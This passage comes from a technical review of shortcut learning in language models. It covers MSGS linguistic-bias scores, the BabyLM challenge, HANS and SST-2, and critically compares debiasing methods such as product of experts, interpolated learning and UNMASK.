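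Lovering and colleagues then fine-tuned pretrained models on 20 datasets of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, each with a grammatical rule and a spurious cue, such as sentence length. The easier the rule was to detect relative to the cue, the fewer counterexamples a model needed before it followed the rule almost perfectly. The rank correlation between relative ease of detection and the number of counterexamples needed was −0.82 for BERT, −0.74 for RoBERTa and −0.67 for T5. In some datasets where the rule was easier to detect than the cue, the models followed it without any counterexamples. The researchers caution that they have not shown that ease of detection causes the choice between rule and cue.

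Some of MSGS's surface features may be easier to learn than others, which could explain their ranking. Title case changes several words in a sentence, while judging length requires some form of counting. The control tasks cannot confirm or rule out this explanation, because a model can learn a feature slowly and still reach a high score by the end of training.

It could also mean that representing a feature and preferring it differ only in degree. A model pretrained on 10 million words might detect the main verb well enough to pass the control, but less easily than it detects "the". More pretraining would then produce the preference by making the grammar easier to detect. Zhang and colleagues' results count against a simple version of this account. They applied the same kind of measure to the MSGS models and found that most of the improvement in linguistic features came within the first 100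 million words, long before the change in preference. But they did not measure the surface features, and they kept the models' parameters fixed, while Lovering and colleagues let them change. Measuring all nine MSGS features in each of the 13 models would be a more direct test.

### Does the preference always need billions of words?

Mueller and Linzen found a preference for grammatical rules after far less pretraining. Their models had to turn statements into questions, and the training examples fitted both the rule that moves the main auxiliary and the rule that moves the first one. In the test, a model pretrained on 5 million words of speech to children put the main auxiliary first 73% of the time. The same architecture reached 46% after pretraining on 10 million words of Wikipedia, and needed a billion to apply the grammatical rule in more than half of cases. With general web text or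 Wikipedia's simplified English edition, it needed about 100 million.

Adding speech addressed to children to 100 million words of Wikipedia did not improve accuracy, which was 27% before and 20% after. Mueller and Linzen suggest that a model might benefit more from seeing the simple language first.

The billion-word threshold in MSGS may therefore depend partly on the text that Warstadt and colleagues chose. But the question-forming task differs from those in MSGS. Adults ask children many questions, so pretraining on speech to children may teach the rule for forming questions directly, whereas no ordinary text teaches a model to sort sentences by the form of the main verb. In a second task, which turned active sentences into passive ones, the models pretrained on speech to children were right 99% of the time, barely more than the 98% for those pretrained on 100 million words of Wikipedia.

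More recent results with small training sets are less encouraging. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026) reports that models trained on about as much language as a child hears learn some of the expected grammatical generalisations, but less efficiently than people. Giving them more direct evidence or text written for adults did not help much. Building in preferences inspired by human learning improved their grammar in general, but not their performance on the generalisations for which evidence is scarce.

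## What an MSGS score shows

There is only weak evidence that a model with a high LBS is less prone to shortcuts in general, so researchers have little basis for using MSGS to predict which models will be reliable on ordinary tasks. The same model can rely on grammar in some MSGS tasks and on surface features in others, and its scores can change a lot when researchers fine-tune it again.

### From MSGS to natural language inference

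Warstadt and colleagues acknowledge the main difficulty, which is that RoBERTa still adopts surface rules when it learns NLI, even though the public RoBERTa-base was the only one of their models with a consistent linguistic bias. They attribute this to the complexity of NLI, which requires knowledge of word meaning and the world as well as syntax. RoBERTa also adopted surface rules in Ravuru and Srivastava's HANS tests.

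One HANS example pairs the premise "The managers heard the secretary resigned" with the hypothesis "The managers heard the secretary". To reject the hypothesis, a model has to parse both sentences and distinguish hearing about someone's resignation from hearing that person. The MSGS task on main verbs only requires it to find the main verb and check its ending.

The most direct test would be to compare the MSGS and HANS scores of many models. Two studies allow a less direct comparison, between LBS and ordinary NLI accuracy, and in both the model with the higher LBS did worse on NLI. *Mean BERTs make erratic language teachers* (Samuel, 2023) compares two similar models trained on 100 million words. LTG-BERT learned only by predicting hidden words, while BootBERT also learned to match the internal representations of a slowly updated copy of itself. BootBERT was more accurate on matched MNLI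 (84.7% against 83.4%) but had a much lower average LBS (−0.68 against −0.43).

Samuel, Charpentier and Wold (2024), in *More Room for Language*, let some models consult a paraphrase of each text during pretraining, then tested them without paraphrases. Access to paraphrases during pretraining raised the largest models' LBS from −0.47 to −0.37. It also made grammatical relations easier to read from the models' representations, but it lowered scores on NLI more than on short-range tasks such as SST-2.

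Neither result rules out a link between LBS and robustness, because a model can raise its ordinary NLI accuracy by using shortcuts. The second result is also uncertain. When Samuel and colleagues added a small layer to the model without paraphrases, its LBS moved from −0.47 to −0.40, although the layer should have made no difference. They attribute this to the high variation of MSGS results.

### The BabyLM Challenge

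MSGS was later used mainly in the first BabyLM Challenge, a 2023 competition to train language models on at most 100 million words, which is more than children hear by the age of 13. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2023) reports on 162 models from 31 teams. The organisers released MSGS only two weeks before the results deadline to discourage teams from tailoring their models to the tests. It counted for 20% of the overall score.

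The organisers kept five control tasks and six ambiguous ones. The ambiguous tasks pair three linguistic features (control constructions, the form of the main verb and the presence of an adjective) with two surface features (whether the sentence contains "the" and whether "the" comes before "a"). This leaves out title case, the hardest surface feature to overcome in 2020, and sentence length, the easiest. The organisers also removed sentences containing words that were rare in the competition's training text, and they did not use inoculation.

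Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues list the LBS of 13 leading models, baselines and larger models for comparison. Eleven of the 13 averages are negative. The table shows six of the models.

| Model | Pretraining text | Average | Control construction vs "the" | Control construction vs word order | Main verb vs "the" | Main verb vs word order | Adjective vs "the" | Adjective vs word order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
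| Contextualizer | 100 million words | 0.24 | 0.88 | 0.71 | −0.32 | 0.30 | 0.21 | −0.35 |
| ELC-BERT | 100 million words | 0.10 | −0.51 | −0.46 | 0.71 | 0.97 | 0.46 | −0.53 |
| ELC-BERT, smaller corpus | 10 million words | −0.01 | 0.02 | −0.71 | 0.95 | 0.50 | −0.26 | −0.59 |
| BootBERT | 100 million words | −0.22 | 0.37 | −0.77 | −0.99 | 0.96 | −0.34 | −0.58 |
| Llama 2 70B | 2 trillion tokens | −0.24 | 0.93 | 0.23 | −0.77 | −0.96 | −0.19 | −0.74 |
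| RoBERTa-base | About 30 billion words | −0.37 | 0.46 | −0.58 | −0.95 | −0.94 | 0.36 | −0.57 |

The two exceptions, ELC-BERT and Contextualizer, beat Llama 2, which was pretrained on thousands of times as much text. In ELC-BERT, each layer receives a weighted sum of the outputs of all earlier layers. Contextualizer was trained on passages made by joining chunks of text from different contexts. Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues conclude that changing a model's architecture or the arrangement of its training text can strengthen its preference for linguistic features.

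The amount of training could also be responsible. ELC-BERT was trained on its 100 million words more than 450 times, and Contextualizer was trained on each chunk in 40 combinations, which gave it as many training samples as a corpus of 4 billion words. These models show that a linguistic preference can develop with fewer than a billion words of distinct text, though it may still have required training on billions of words, counting repetitions.

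RoBERTa-base is the most puzzling case because the same public model leaned towards grammar in 2020 but leans clearly towards surface features here. The tasks, sentence filtering and fine-tuning settings all differ, and Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues warn against comparing their scores with those from the full datasets. Still, if the LBS measured a stable property of a model, these changes should not reverse the score's sign.

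### Positive totals from negative preferences

The competition's main results look much better for the models. They give MSGS scores of 0.26 for Llama 2, 0.47 for ELC-BERT and 0.58 for Contextualizer. These figures apparently average all 11 tasks, including the five controls, which do not measure a preference. If c is a model's average on the controls and b its average on the ambiguous tasks, the total is

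(5c + 6b) / 11.

A model with perfect control scores and no preference would get a total of 0.45, and one that always followed the surface rule would get −0.09. Llama 2's total of 0.26 is consistent with its average of about −0.25 on the ambiguous tasks if its control scores averaged 0.87. That average is plausible, since *Mini Minds* (Proskurina, Metzler and Velcin, 2023) reports control scores above 0.9 for all the small models it compares, except on control constructions. A model can therefore get a total of 0.26 even if it usually prefers surface features.

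The exception for control constructions also affects what a score means because the BabyLM averages, unlike the 2020 results, include all six ambiguous tasks even for models that failed the controls. A negative score may therefore mean that a model never learned the linguistic feature.

### Averages near zero

After training on 10 million words, ELC-BERT strongly preferred the main verb's form over the presence of "the" (0.95) and word order over control constructions (−0.71). Its preferences cancelled out, so its average of −0.01 suggests that it had none.

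The spread of the scores distinguishes the two cases. For any set of scores,

average of the squared scores = (average score)² + (standard deviation)².

If a model guesses on every task, its scores have an average and a standard deviation close to 0, whereas ELC-BERT's six scores have a standard deviation of 0.59. The standard deviation also helps distinguish guessing from mixed results across repeated runs of one task. If a model adopted the linguistic rule in half of the runs and the surface rule in the other half, its average would be 0 but its standard deviation would be 1.

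A model's preference for a given linguistic feature can depend on which surface feature is the alternative. When the linguistic feature was the main verb's form, BootBERT scored −0.99 against the presence of "the" and 0.96 against word order.

### How much the score varies

The BabyLM scores come from one set of predictions per model. Samuel instead fine-tuned each model 15 times on each ambiguous task, using three learning rates and five random seeds, and plotted all 90 results per model. The table shows the averages and standard deviations for four of these models, which he either pretrained or took from the competition's baselines.

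| Model | LBS after 100 million words | LBS after 10 million words |
|---|---|---|
| OPT | −0.44 ± 0.09 | −0.64 ± 0.10 |
| RoBERTa | −0.66 ± 0.27 | −0.67 ± 0.12 |
| LTG-BERT | −0.43 ± 0.11 | −0.43 ± 0.35 |
| BootBERT | −0.68 ± 0.13 | −0.77 ± 0.10 |

The standard deviations combine the effects of the learning rate and the seed, so they do not show which matters more. The spread is often as large as the differences between models. For LTG-BERT trained on 10 million words, scores within one standard deviation of the mean range from −0.77 to −0.08.

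BootBERT's average score fell from −0.22 in the official results to −0.68 in the repeated runs. Chance may not explain the whole drop, because Samuel also changed the procedure. He used fixed learning rates and did not stop training early. The competition used the same examples to tune and test models, which can inflate scores when teams choose the settings that work best.

Most of the gap between LTG-BERT and BootBERT arose because LTG-BERT reliably generalized from the form of the main verb and BootBERT did not. Their other results were similar. BootBERT's official 0.96 on one of the main-verb tasks may therefore have been a lucky run. ELC-BERT, a modified LTG-BERT, also scored high on the main-verb tasks, so its positive average may come more from this one feature than from a general tendency to use grammar.

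### Why a preference may not carry over

In Lovering and colleagues' account, a model's choice between two features depends on how easily it can detect each one and on how many training examples separate them. An LBS would then describe one pair of features at one level of evidence, which helps explain why it reveals little about other tasks. A model could score high on one pair and low on another.

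This fits the effect of inoculation and the large differences between surface features. Relative ease could also explain why RoBERTa leans towards grammar on the full MSGS but uses shortcuts in NLI. Finding the main verb may be only slightly harder than finding "the", whereas working out whether one sentence entails another is much harder than checking for shared words. A lack of evidence in MNLI cannot explain the difference, because MNLI has at least a few pairs (261) that contradict the word-matching heuristic, while an MSGS task without inoculation has no such examples.

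BootBERT's official scores do not fit the simplest version of the account, in which each feature has a fixed level of difficulty and the easiest one wins:

- Word order beat control constructions, which beat the presence of "the". Word order should therefore be easier to detect than "the".
- The presence of "the" beat the main verb's form, which beat word order. "The" should therefore be easier to detect than word order.

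The two claims cannot both be true. A feature may be easier to detect in some sets of sentences than in others, or one of the results may be due to chance. Samuel's repeated runs make the second explanation quite likely.

The account also suggests that the BabyLM version loses useful information by leaving out inoculation. Seven of the 13 models scored between −0.95 and −1 when the main verb's form competed with "the". With inoculation, some of them might have switched to the linguistic rule after 10 counterexamples and others only after 100, but their scores are nearly the same.

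### Later BabyLM rounds

The BabyLM organisers dropped MSGS after the first round. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (Hu, Mueller and colleagues, 2024) describes the text tasks as largely the same as in 2023 but does not list MSGS. The new hidden test was EWoK, which covers world knowledge. MSGS is also missing from the 2025 tasks described in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) and from the official 2026 list given in *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026).

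The organisers give no reason for the change in their descriptions of these evaluations. One possible reason is the computation required, since every MSGS task needs a separately fine-tuned model. Charpentier and colleagues mention complaints about the computation needed for fine-tuning in earlier rounds, and they responded by shortening or removing some of the remaining fine-tuning tasks. The instability of the scores would have been another good reason.

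### Limits of the test and replies to them

MSGS covers only nine features, and the BabyLM version covers five. Both surface features in that version involve the word "the", so an unusual sensitivity to it could affect all six scores. The features are also tied to English. A language without articles would need different surface features, and one without an "-ing" form would need a different test of the main verb. Defenders can reply that a small set of known features makes the results interpretable, because in naturally occurring text a model might use some third cue that nobody noticed.

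MSGS sentences come from templates and are often strange. Warstadt and colleagues reply that plausibility is unrelated to the features, but this is less convincing for the BabyLM models, whose training text was mostly transcribed or scripted speech. Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues removed unfamiliar words from the tests, but they acknowledge that the sentences still differ from the training text in length, syntactic complexity and style.

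Samuel argues that fine-tuned tests in general make it hard to separate what a model knew beforehand from what it learned during the test. Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues reply that training on one narrow task adds little to a model's general knowledge of language, although they concede that fine-tuned tests are more confounded than those without training. They had first tried prompting their baseline models with MSGS tasks, but the models often did no better than chance. A more basic reply is that MSGS is meant to measure inductive bias, which can only show in what a model learns from examples.

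## Comparing training methods on these tests

Researchers have proposed many training methods to make models rely less on shortcuts, and they often compare these methods on HANS. They use MSGS and SST-2 less for this purpose.

### The usual protocol

A typical study fine-tunes one copy of a model on MNLI or SNLI normally and another with the new method, then tests both on the ordinary test set and HANS. Accuracy on the ordinary test set shows whether the new method lowers performance on the original task. Accuracy on the non-entailed HANS pairs shows whether the model has stopped following the heuristics, provided that accuracy on the entailed pairs stays high. Because HANS scores vary so much between training runs, a careful study repeats the experiment with several random seeds and reports the spread.

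HANS needs to be kept out of the training data if it is to test for shortcut learning. *Using Focal Loss to Fight Shallow Heuristics* (2022) uses HANS both as a test and as a source of extra training examples. When a model has trained on HANS examples, its HANS score mostly measures how well it learned HANS itself.

None of the studies below uses all four of SNLI, HANS, MSGS and SST-2. Ravuru and Srivastava come closest, using all but MSGS. They train on MNLI, test on SNLI and HANS, and run a separate experiment on SST-2.

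### Product of experts

The method called product of experts (PoE) pairs the main model with a deliberately limited one, the bias-only model, which receives only the suspected cues. It works as follows:

1. Train the bias-only model to predict the label from the cues, such as the share of hypothesis words that occur in the premise.
2. For each training example, multiply the two models' probabilities for each label and rescale the results so that they add up to 1.
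3. Adjust the main model to make this combined prediction more accurate.
4. At test time, discard the bias-only model.

For an example x with cues b, the combined probability of label y is

p(y | x) = p<sub>main</sub>(y | x) p<sub>bias</sub>(y | b) / Σ<sub>k</sub> p<sub>main</sub>(k | x) p<sub>bias</sub>(k | b),

where k runs over all the labels. If the bias-only model already gets an example right, the main model has little left to learn from it.

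Suppose the main model is untrained and gives each of the three NLI labels a probability of 1/3. For pairs with complete word overlap, the bias-only model gives entailment a probability of 0.9 and the other two labels 0.05 each. The training signal, which is how strongly training raises the main model's score for the correct label, is 1 minus the predicted probability of that label.

| Pair with complete overlap | Signal in ordinary training | Signal with product of experts |
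|---|---|---|
| Correct label is entailment | 0.67 | 0.10 |
| Correct label is neutral or contradiction | 0.67 | 0.95 |

McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 pairs in MNLI that fit the shortcut and 261 exceptions. In ordinary training, the total signal from the pairs that fit is about eight times as large as the total from the exceptions (1,439 against 174). With product of experts, the total from the exceptions is slightly larger (248 against 216).

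The method can also overcorrect, because the main model learns less from any easy example, including those that teach real inferences. In Rajaee and colleagues' tests, a method of this type made BERT reject many entailed HANS pairs as well as non-entailed ones.

### Reweighting, balancing and mixing examples

Other methods change how much each example counts. Just Train Twice (JTT) trains one model, then trains a second with more weight on the training examples the first got wrong. Group distributionally robust optimisation (GroupDRO) divides the data into groups, such as entailed pairs with high overlap and non-entailed pairs with high overlap, and gives the most weight to the group with the highest loss. Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) retrains only the model's last layer, on data with balanced groups. It depends on the rest of the model already representing what the task requires.

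Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller (2025), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning*, propose mixing examples instead. They first train a very small model on the task. The examples it gets right form the majority, which probably fits the shortcuts, and those it gets wrong form the minority. Whenever the main model trains on a majority example x<sub>i</sub>, the method picks a random minority example x<sub>j</sub> with the same label and blends their internal representations:

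z = (1 − λ)h(x<sub>i</sub>) + λh(x<sub>j</sub>), with λ drawn at random between 0 and 0.5,

where h(x) is the model's representation of x. An entailed pair with high overlap might thus take on some features of an entailed pair with a negation in its hypothesis. The label stays correct because both examples share it, but the shortcut becomes less useful for predicting it.

Korakakis and colleagues trained BERT on MNLI with each method, using five seeds. The table shows averages and standard deviations.

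| Method | MNLI | HANS, overall |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 84.9 ± 0.3 | 62.4 ± 1.3 |
| Product of experts | 83.8 ± 0.7 | 69.7 ± 1.5 |
| JTT | 84.1 ± 0.4 | 71.8 ± 0.5 |
| DFR | 84.4 ± 0.5 | 72.3 ± 0.9 |
| GroupDRO | 84.3 ± 0.4 | 72.5 ± 0.6 |
| Interpolated learning | 84.6 ± 0.5 | 75.6 ± 0.7 |

Interpolated learning raised accuracy on HANS by 13.2 points and lowered it on MNLI by 0.3, a drop within the variation between runs. It also helped larger models, for example raising RoBERTa-large from 74.7% to 80.1% on HANS. RoBERTa-large's accuracy on PAWS, the set of misleadingly similar sentence pairs, rose from 45.4% to 60.5%. For BERT trained on SST-2 and tested on sentiment data from other sources, the method raised accuracy from 87.2% to 90.1%.

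Korakakis and colleagues also measured how easily a classifier could detect word overlap from BERT's internal representations. Product of experts made overlap easier to detect than ordinary training did (3.9 against 2.9, where higher means easier), while interpolated learning left it about the same (2.7). A model's answers can therefore rely less on a cue even when the cue is easier to detect in its representations.

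The same paper also reports that ordinary BERT's MNLI accuracy fell from 84.9% to 41.8% when 5% of the training examples were given wrong labels. This is hard to believe, because so little noise normally lowers accuracy by only a few points. Something else may have gone wrong in that experiment.

### UNMASK

Most of these methods need someone to name the cues or rely on a weak model's errors to stand in for them. Ravuru and Srivastava designed UNMASK, released in August 2026, to find the cues automatically and check that a model uses them before trying to remove their influence. For NLI, it has four stages:

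1. **Propose cues.** The language model GPT-4o reads 5,000 MNLI pairs in small batches, without their labels, and suggests surface patterns. It writes each one as a line of code that is true or false for any pair, such as whether more than half of the words overlap.
2. **Check the data.** The program removes duplicates and faulty code, then keeps patterns that go with a label in one part of the data and again in another. This reduced 625 suggestions to 10.
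3. **Check the model.** GPT-4o edits pairs to remove a pattern without changing the correct label. A second language model, Qwen3-32B, labels each edited pair without being told the intended answer, and the program discards edits that seem to change the label. A cue counts as used if removing it lowers the model's probability for the associated label by more than 3 percentage points on average and the drop is statistically significant.
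4. **Retrain.** The same lines of code divide the training data into groups by cue and label, which methods such as DFR and product of experts can then use.

In each of the three training runs, BERT used nine of the ten cues and RoBERTa used six. Three of the cues were versions of word overlap, and removing them lowered BERT's probability for entailment by 11 to 15 points. Removing negation from the hypothesis lowered BERT's probability for contradiction by 8 points. The three cues that only BERT used were combinations of words associated with contradiction, such as "and" or "but" in the premise with "never" or "always" in the hypothesis.

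The results for the remaining cue, "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis, are inconclusive. Neither model seemed to use it, but the test included only 27 edited pairs. The estimated effect on BERT was 7.4 points, almost the same as for negation, and the test had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting an effect that large.

The edits are imperfect too. A human reviewer checked 50 of the accepted NLI edits and found that 5, including borderline cases, had changed the correct label. In Ravuru and Srivastava's example, the edited hypothesis contains "cannot", yet the program counts the negation as removed because its word list includes "can't" but not "cannot". The edits also remove several cues at once when the cues occur together, so the measured effect may not be due to one cue alone.

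On SST-2, the ten patterns were groups of opinion words, such as "best" and "terrific". Only five occurred often enough to test. The test used one training run of BERT, and the model did not count as using any of the five. Removing them changed the model's probability by about a quarter of a point on average. This result does not establish Ravuru and Srivastava's conclusion that the model has learned to ignore these correlations. The edit had to preserve the sentence's positive or negative sentiment, so other words still expressed the opinion. A model that relied heavily on "terrific" could give the same answer after the edit by relying on another word of praise.

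### What retraining with UNMASK achieved

The best method for HANS was a version of product of experts that also gives more weight to rare combinations of cue and label. It raised BERT's overall accuracy from 52.4% to 65.0% and lowered its accuracy on matched MNLI by at most 1.2 points. The table shows averages and standard deviations over three seeds, in per cent.

| Model and method | HANS, overall | Non-entailed: lexical overlap | Non-entailed: subsequence | Non-entailed: constituent |
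|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, ordinary | 52.4 ± 1.7 | 9.5 ± 9.8 | 1.4 ± 1.2 | 5.3 ± 0.9 |
| BERT, product of experts | 63.8 ± 4.1 | 54.3 ± 18.9 | 15.3 ± 2.7 | 29.0 ± 1.9 |
| BERT, product of experts with weights | 65.0 ± 4.4 | 55.5 ± 18.5 | 19.3 ± 5.3 | 34.7 ± 0.9 |
| BERT, JTT | 58.2 ± 2.1 | 34.2 ± 6.6 | 25.5 ± 3.6 | 34.0 ± 1.0 |
| RoBERTa, ordinary | 74.5 ± 1.4 | 80.5 ± 5.5 | 30.2 ± 6.7 | 40.7 ± 4.4 |
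| RoBERTa, product of experts with weights | 78.6 ± 0.6 | 90.2 ± 3.4 | 39.8 ± 6.8 | 55.2 ± 3.8 |

Even after the best treatment, BERT accepted about 80% of the false subsequences.

Ravuru and Srivastava report that accuracy on entailed pairs stayed above 97% for every method except one not shown here, but this appears inconsistent with their other figures. With the best method, BERT's three non-entailed scores average 36.5%. Since half of the HANS pairs are entailed, an overall accuracy of 65.0% implies about 93.5% on the entailed pairs (2 × 65.0 − 36.5). The same calculation gives about 85% for JTT. Some of the improvement on non-entailed pairs therefore came from a greater tendency to answer "non-entailment", especially with JTT.

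They also tested whether UNMASK's elaborate search was necessary by running product of experts with only the ten single words most closely associated with a label. BERT scored 60.5% on HANS and 40.1% on the non-entailed lexical overlap pairs. This comparison used one seed. With UNMASK's cues, the lexical overlap score ranged from 37.4% to 74.7% across three seeds, so their advantage over single words is uncertain. The single-word result is surprising because a bias-only model that checks only for certain words cannot detect overlap. Much of the improvement on HANS must come from something other than discounting the overlap cue, perhaps from greater emphasis on difficult examples in general.

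A better HANS score did not mean a better SST-2 score. Ravuru and Srivastava applied their NLI models to SST-2 without further training by turning the choice of sentiment into an entailment question. Ordinary RoBERTa scored 81.2%, and the version with the best HANS score scored 80.5%. JTT raised RoBERTa's SST-2 score to 84.2%, although it had lowered the model's HANS accuracy by 2 points.

### Explanations written by people

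Ludan and colleagues found that training GPT-3 to explain its answers made it more robust to planted cues. Ross and colleagues had less encouraging results with the cues that occur naturally in SNLI. They fine-tuned six models from the T5, BART and GPT-2 families, with 140 to 774 million parameters, on 1,000 to 100,000 SNLI examples. They trained one version of each model to give only the label, and another on each example twice, once with the label alone and once with the label followed by a human-written explanation. They averaged the results over five seeds and chose training settings by accuracy on SNLI, not HANS.

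With few training examples, explanations generally made the BART and GPT-2 models more robust. With more examples, explanations made every model in these two families except the larger BART less accurate on SNLI items whose cues point to the wrong label. They also made the smaller BART worse on HANS. Explanations made both T5 models worse on HANS at every amount of training data, but they narrowed the larger T5's gap between easy and hard SNLI items when it had at least 5,000 examples. Within each family, the larger model benefited more from explanations.

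Output order may explain part of the difference from Ludan and colleagues' results. Their model wrote the explanation first, so the explanation could influence the label. Ross and colleagues' models gave the label first, so explanations could help only by changing what the models learned during training. Ludan and colleagues also planted a single strong cue, whereas SNLI's natural cues are mostly weak.

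### Instructions about which cues to use

A researcher who knows which shortcut to avoid can also describe it in words. *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*, a study from September 2026, turns such descriptions into part of the training objective. The model sees each example in three forms: alone, with good advice, and with bad advice. The training loss is

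L = L<sub>0</sub> + λ(L<sub>+</sub> − γL<sub>−</sub>),

where the three terms are the model's losses on the correct answer in these three forms. Training minimises L, so the minus sign pushes the model away from giving the correct answer when it has received bad advice. This is meant to separate the correct answer from the bad rule. The weight γ is only 0.1, and the model receives no advice at test time.

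For HANS, the good advice was to use the full meaning of both sentences and not to predict entailment just because they share words or because the hypothesis is a subsequence or constituent of the premise. The bad advice was to predict entailment for those reasons. The experimenters fine-tuned two models, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters, on 1,000 MNLI examples.

| Model and method | MNLI, matched | HANS, entailed | HANS, non-entailed |
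|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 8B, ordinary | 92.0% | 99.9% | 39.2% |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B, good advice in training prompts | 91.7% | 98.9% | 42.3% |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B, contrasting advice | 91.5% | 98.7% | 47.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, ordinary | 92.8% | 99.2% | 45.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, good advice in training prompts | 92.8% | 99.5% | 43.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, contrasting advice | 92.9% | 99.0% | 50.3% |

Size alone did not prevent the shortcut. Both models are more than 60 times as large as BERT, yet after ordinary fine-tuning they labeled most of the false hypotheses as entailed. The contrasting advice reduced these errors with almost no loss of accuracy on entailed pairs. The study does not report the spread of these scores, so it is unclear how much of the 8-point and 5-point gains would remain in repeated runs.

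Lamb, Davies and colleagues (2025) introduced Focus Instruction Tuning in *Focus on This, Not That! Steering LLMs with Adaptive Feature Specification*. The method trains a model to rely on a named feature or ignore it, as the user requests. If the instruction is to focus on a spurious cue, the training target is the label tied to that cue, even when that label is wrong for the task.

In one experiment, Lamb and colleagues trained and tested Llama 3.1 8B on HANS pairs. They tied lexical overlap to entailment and the constituent pattern to non-entailment, and kept subsequences for testing only. The model followed instructions about the two heuristics from training well but did worse on subsequences. They suggest that it was confused because some pairs fit all three heuristics. Another, simpler reason may be that a model told to rely on subsequences cannot know which label they should indicate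 if it has never seen them paired with one.

They also had a language model insert "Pineapple" or "Bayesian" into sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, the source of SST-2. In the training data, neither word predicted the sentiment. When told to ignore the inserted word, Mistral 7B trained with their method was right 95.4% of the time, compared with 95.1% after ordinary fine-tuning. When told to follow the word, the figures were 99.9% and 44.5%. The method gives users control over the model, but the experiment could not show much protection against shortcuts, because the training data contained none to learn.

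### Influence tuning on MSGS

Han and Tsvetkov (2021), in *Influence Tuning*, used MSGS to test whether a training method can change which rule a model adopts. They measure how much one training example t influences the model's answer on another example p by comparing the changes in the parameters that each example calls for:

I(t, p) = ∇L(t) · ∇L(p) / (‖∇L(t)‖ ‖∇L(p)‖),

where ∇L is the gradient of the loss, the list of numbers that shows how the loss would respond to a small change in each parameter. The result is 1 if both examples push the model in the same direction and −1 if they push in opposite directions.

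Suppose that p is a sentence whose main verb ends in "-ing" and whose first word is "the". Other sentences with an "-ing" main verb should influence the answer equally whether they begin with "the" or "a". If those beginning with "the" have more influence, the model is probably using the first word. Influence tuning therefore adds a second loss,

J = (average influence of examples with the same cue − average influence of examples with a different cue)²,

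where all the examples have the same label as p. With averages of 0.6 and 0.4, for instance, J is 0.04. Training alternates between reducing the ordinary loss and reducing J.

Han and Tsvetkov trained a BERT model to separate short sentences from long ones after adding one of two tokens to each sentence. The token matched the length 90% of the time. The model reached 100% accuracy on its training data, so accuracy couldn't show whether it relied on the token. But for a typical sentence, training examples with the same token had an average influence 0.15 higher than those with the other token. In controlled tests on two datasets, including MSGS, influence tuning clearly outperformed adversarial training, which is meant to remove the cue from the model's representations.

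Influence tuning can only compare examples whose cue value is known. It also needs examples with the same label but different cues, which in MSGS means at least a few inoculation sentences. It can therefore make better use of counterexamples but still requires them.

### How far to trust the gains

Many methods target the heuristics that HANS tests. The training advice in the September 2026 study includes all three, so its HANS result shows that a model can learn to avoid a shortcut that someone has described, but not that it would avoid an unknown one. UNMASK and interpolated learning partly avoid this problem, since nobody gives them a list of cues. But GPT-4o was probably trained on text about word overlap and negation in MNLI, which researchers have discussed since 2018. Its suggestions may come partly from that text, so finding those cues is weak evidence that it would find new ones.

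Researchers can also tune a method on HANS without training on it, by trying several versions and reporting the one that scores best. This is especially misleading because scores vary between runs. If five versions are equally good and their scores have a standard deviation of 4.4 points, as for the best UNMASK method on BERT, the highest of five single runs will be about 5 points above the true average. The September 2026 study avoided this by not using HANS to choose settings. Korakakis and colleagues compared four ways of choosing λ by their results on MNLI and HANS, and the one they used in their main experiments did best. They had reason to expect this, because keeping λ below 0.5 leaves the original example dominant, but the choice may still have favoured their method slightly.

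The 12.6-point gain in overall accuracy for BERT with UNMASK is too large to be explained by variation between seeds alone, since it is more than four times its standard error of about 2.7 points. But the two versions of product of experts differ by only 1.2 points, with a standard error of about 3.5, so three seeds are too few to tell which is better.

Differences between studies are a bigger problem than differences between seeds. Ordinary BERT scored 52.4% on HANS in Ravuru and Srivastava's experiments and 62.4% in those of Korakakis and colleagues, so the best BERT result with UNMASK is only 2.6 points above the other study's baseline. Training length may explain part of the gap. If Ravuru and Srivastava used the full MNLI training set, BERT received at most about 1,900 updates under their listed settings, compared with 4,400 for RoBERTa, and Tu and colleagues found that HANS accuracy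 keeps rising after MNLI accuracy levels off. Results for DFR also differed. It added 9.9 points for Korakakis and colleagues, but when Ravuru and Srivastava retrained BERT's last layer, HANS accuracy did not improve and MNLI accuracy fell by 3.4 points. A method's improvement is therefore meaningful only when measured against an ordinary model from the same study.

If the shortcut was helping on the ordinary test, removing it should lower ordinary accuracy somewhat. For the strict word-matching heuristic the loss should be tiny, since very few MNLI pairs have hypotheses made up entirely of the premise's words. A larger loss suggests that the method has also removed useful information. One method that Ravuru and Srivastava tested erases the directions in BERT's representations that correspond to the cues, and it lowered accuracy on matched MNLI by about 15 points.

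A poor HANS score can also have a cause unrelated to shortcuts. *A Generative Approach for Mitigating Structural Biases in Natural Language Inference* (2021) reports low HANS accuracy for a method meant to reduce reliance on overlap, and suggests that HANS was too unlike anything the model had seen. The training sentences often had 20 or 30 tokens, with only one or two shared between premise and hypothesis, whereas HANS pairs share almost all their tokens. The method also hides many words from the model during training, but almost none in HANS pairs.

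## Language models that answer from a prompt

The training methods compared above all use labelled examples of a task, but a model that answers from a prompt may never have trained on any. If it still follows a shortcut, the model may have learned it in pretraining, from examples in the prompt, or in instruction tuning, the stage of training that teaches a model to follow requests. Instruction tuning can include the datasets discussed here. For example, the open model OLMo 2 trained on prompts made from e-SNLI, the version of SNLI with written explanations.

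Scores from prompting are also harder to interpret. They can change a lot with the wording of the question, the model may tend to give one answer whatever the input, and its pretraining text may include the test items.

### HANS without fine-tuning

In 2022, developers tested Megatron-Turing NLG, a model with 530 billion parameters, on HANS by prompting. Without solved examples, the model assigned only 70% of its probability on average to the two permitted answers, "True" and "False", and it strongly favoured one of them. With two examples in the prompt, it assigned all of its probability to the permitted answers, and accuracy was about 70%. Accuracy rose to 73% when both examples had the same label, and to 78.6% when the developers used more examples and moved the threshold for choosing between the answers. Moving the threshold does not improve a model's grasp of grammar, so the lower scores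 partly reflected the setup.

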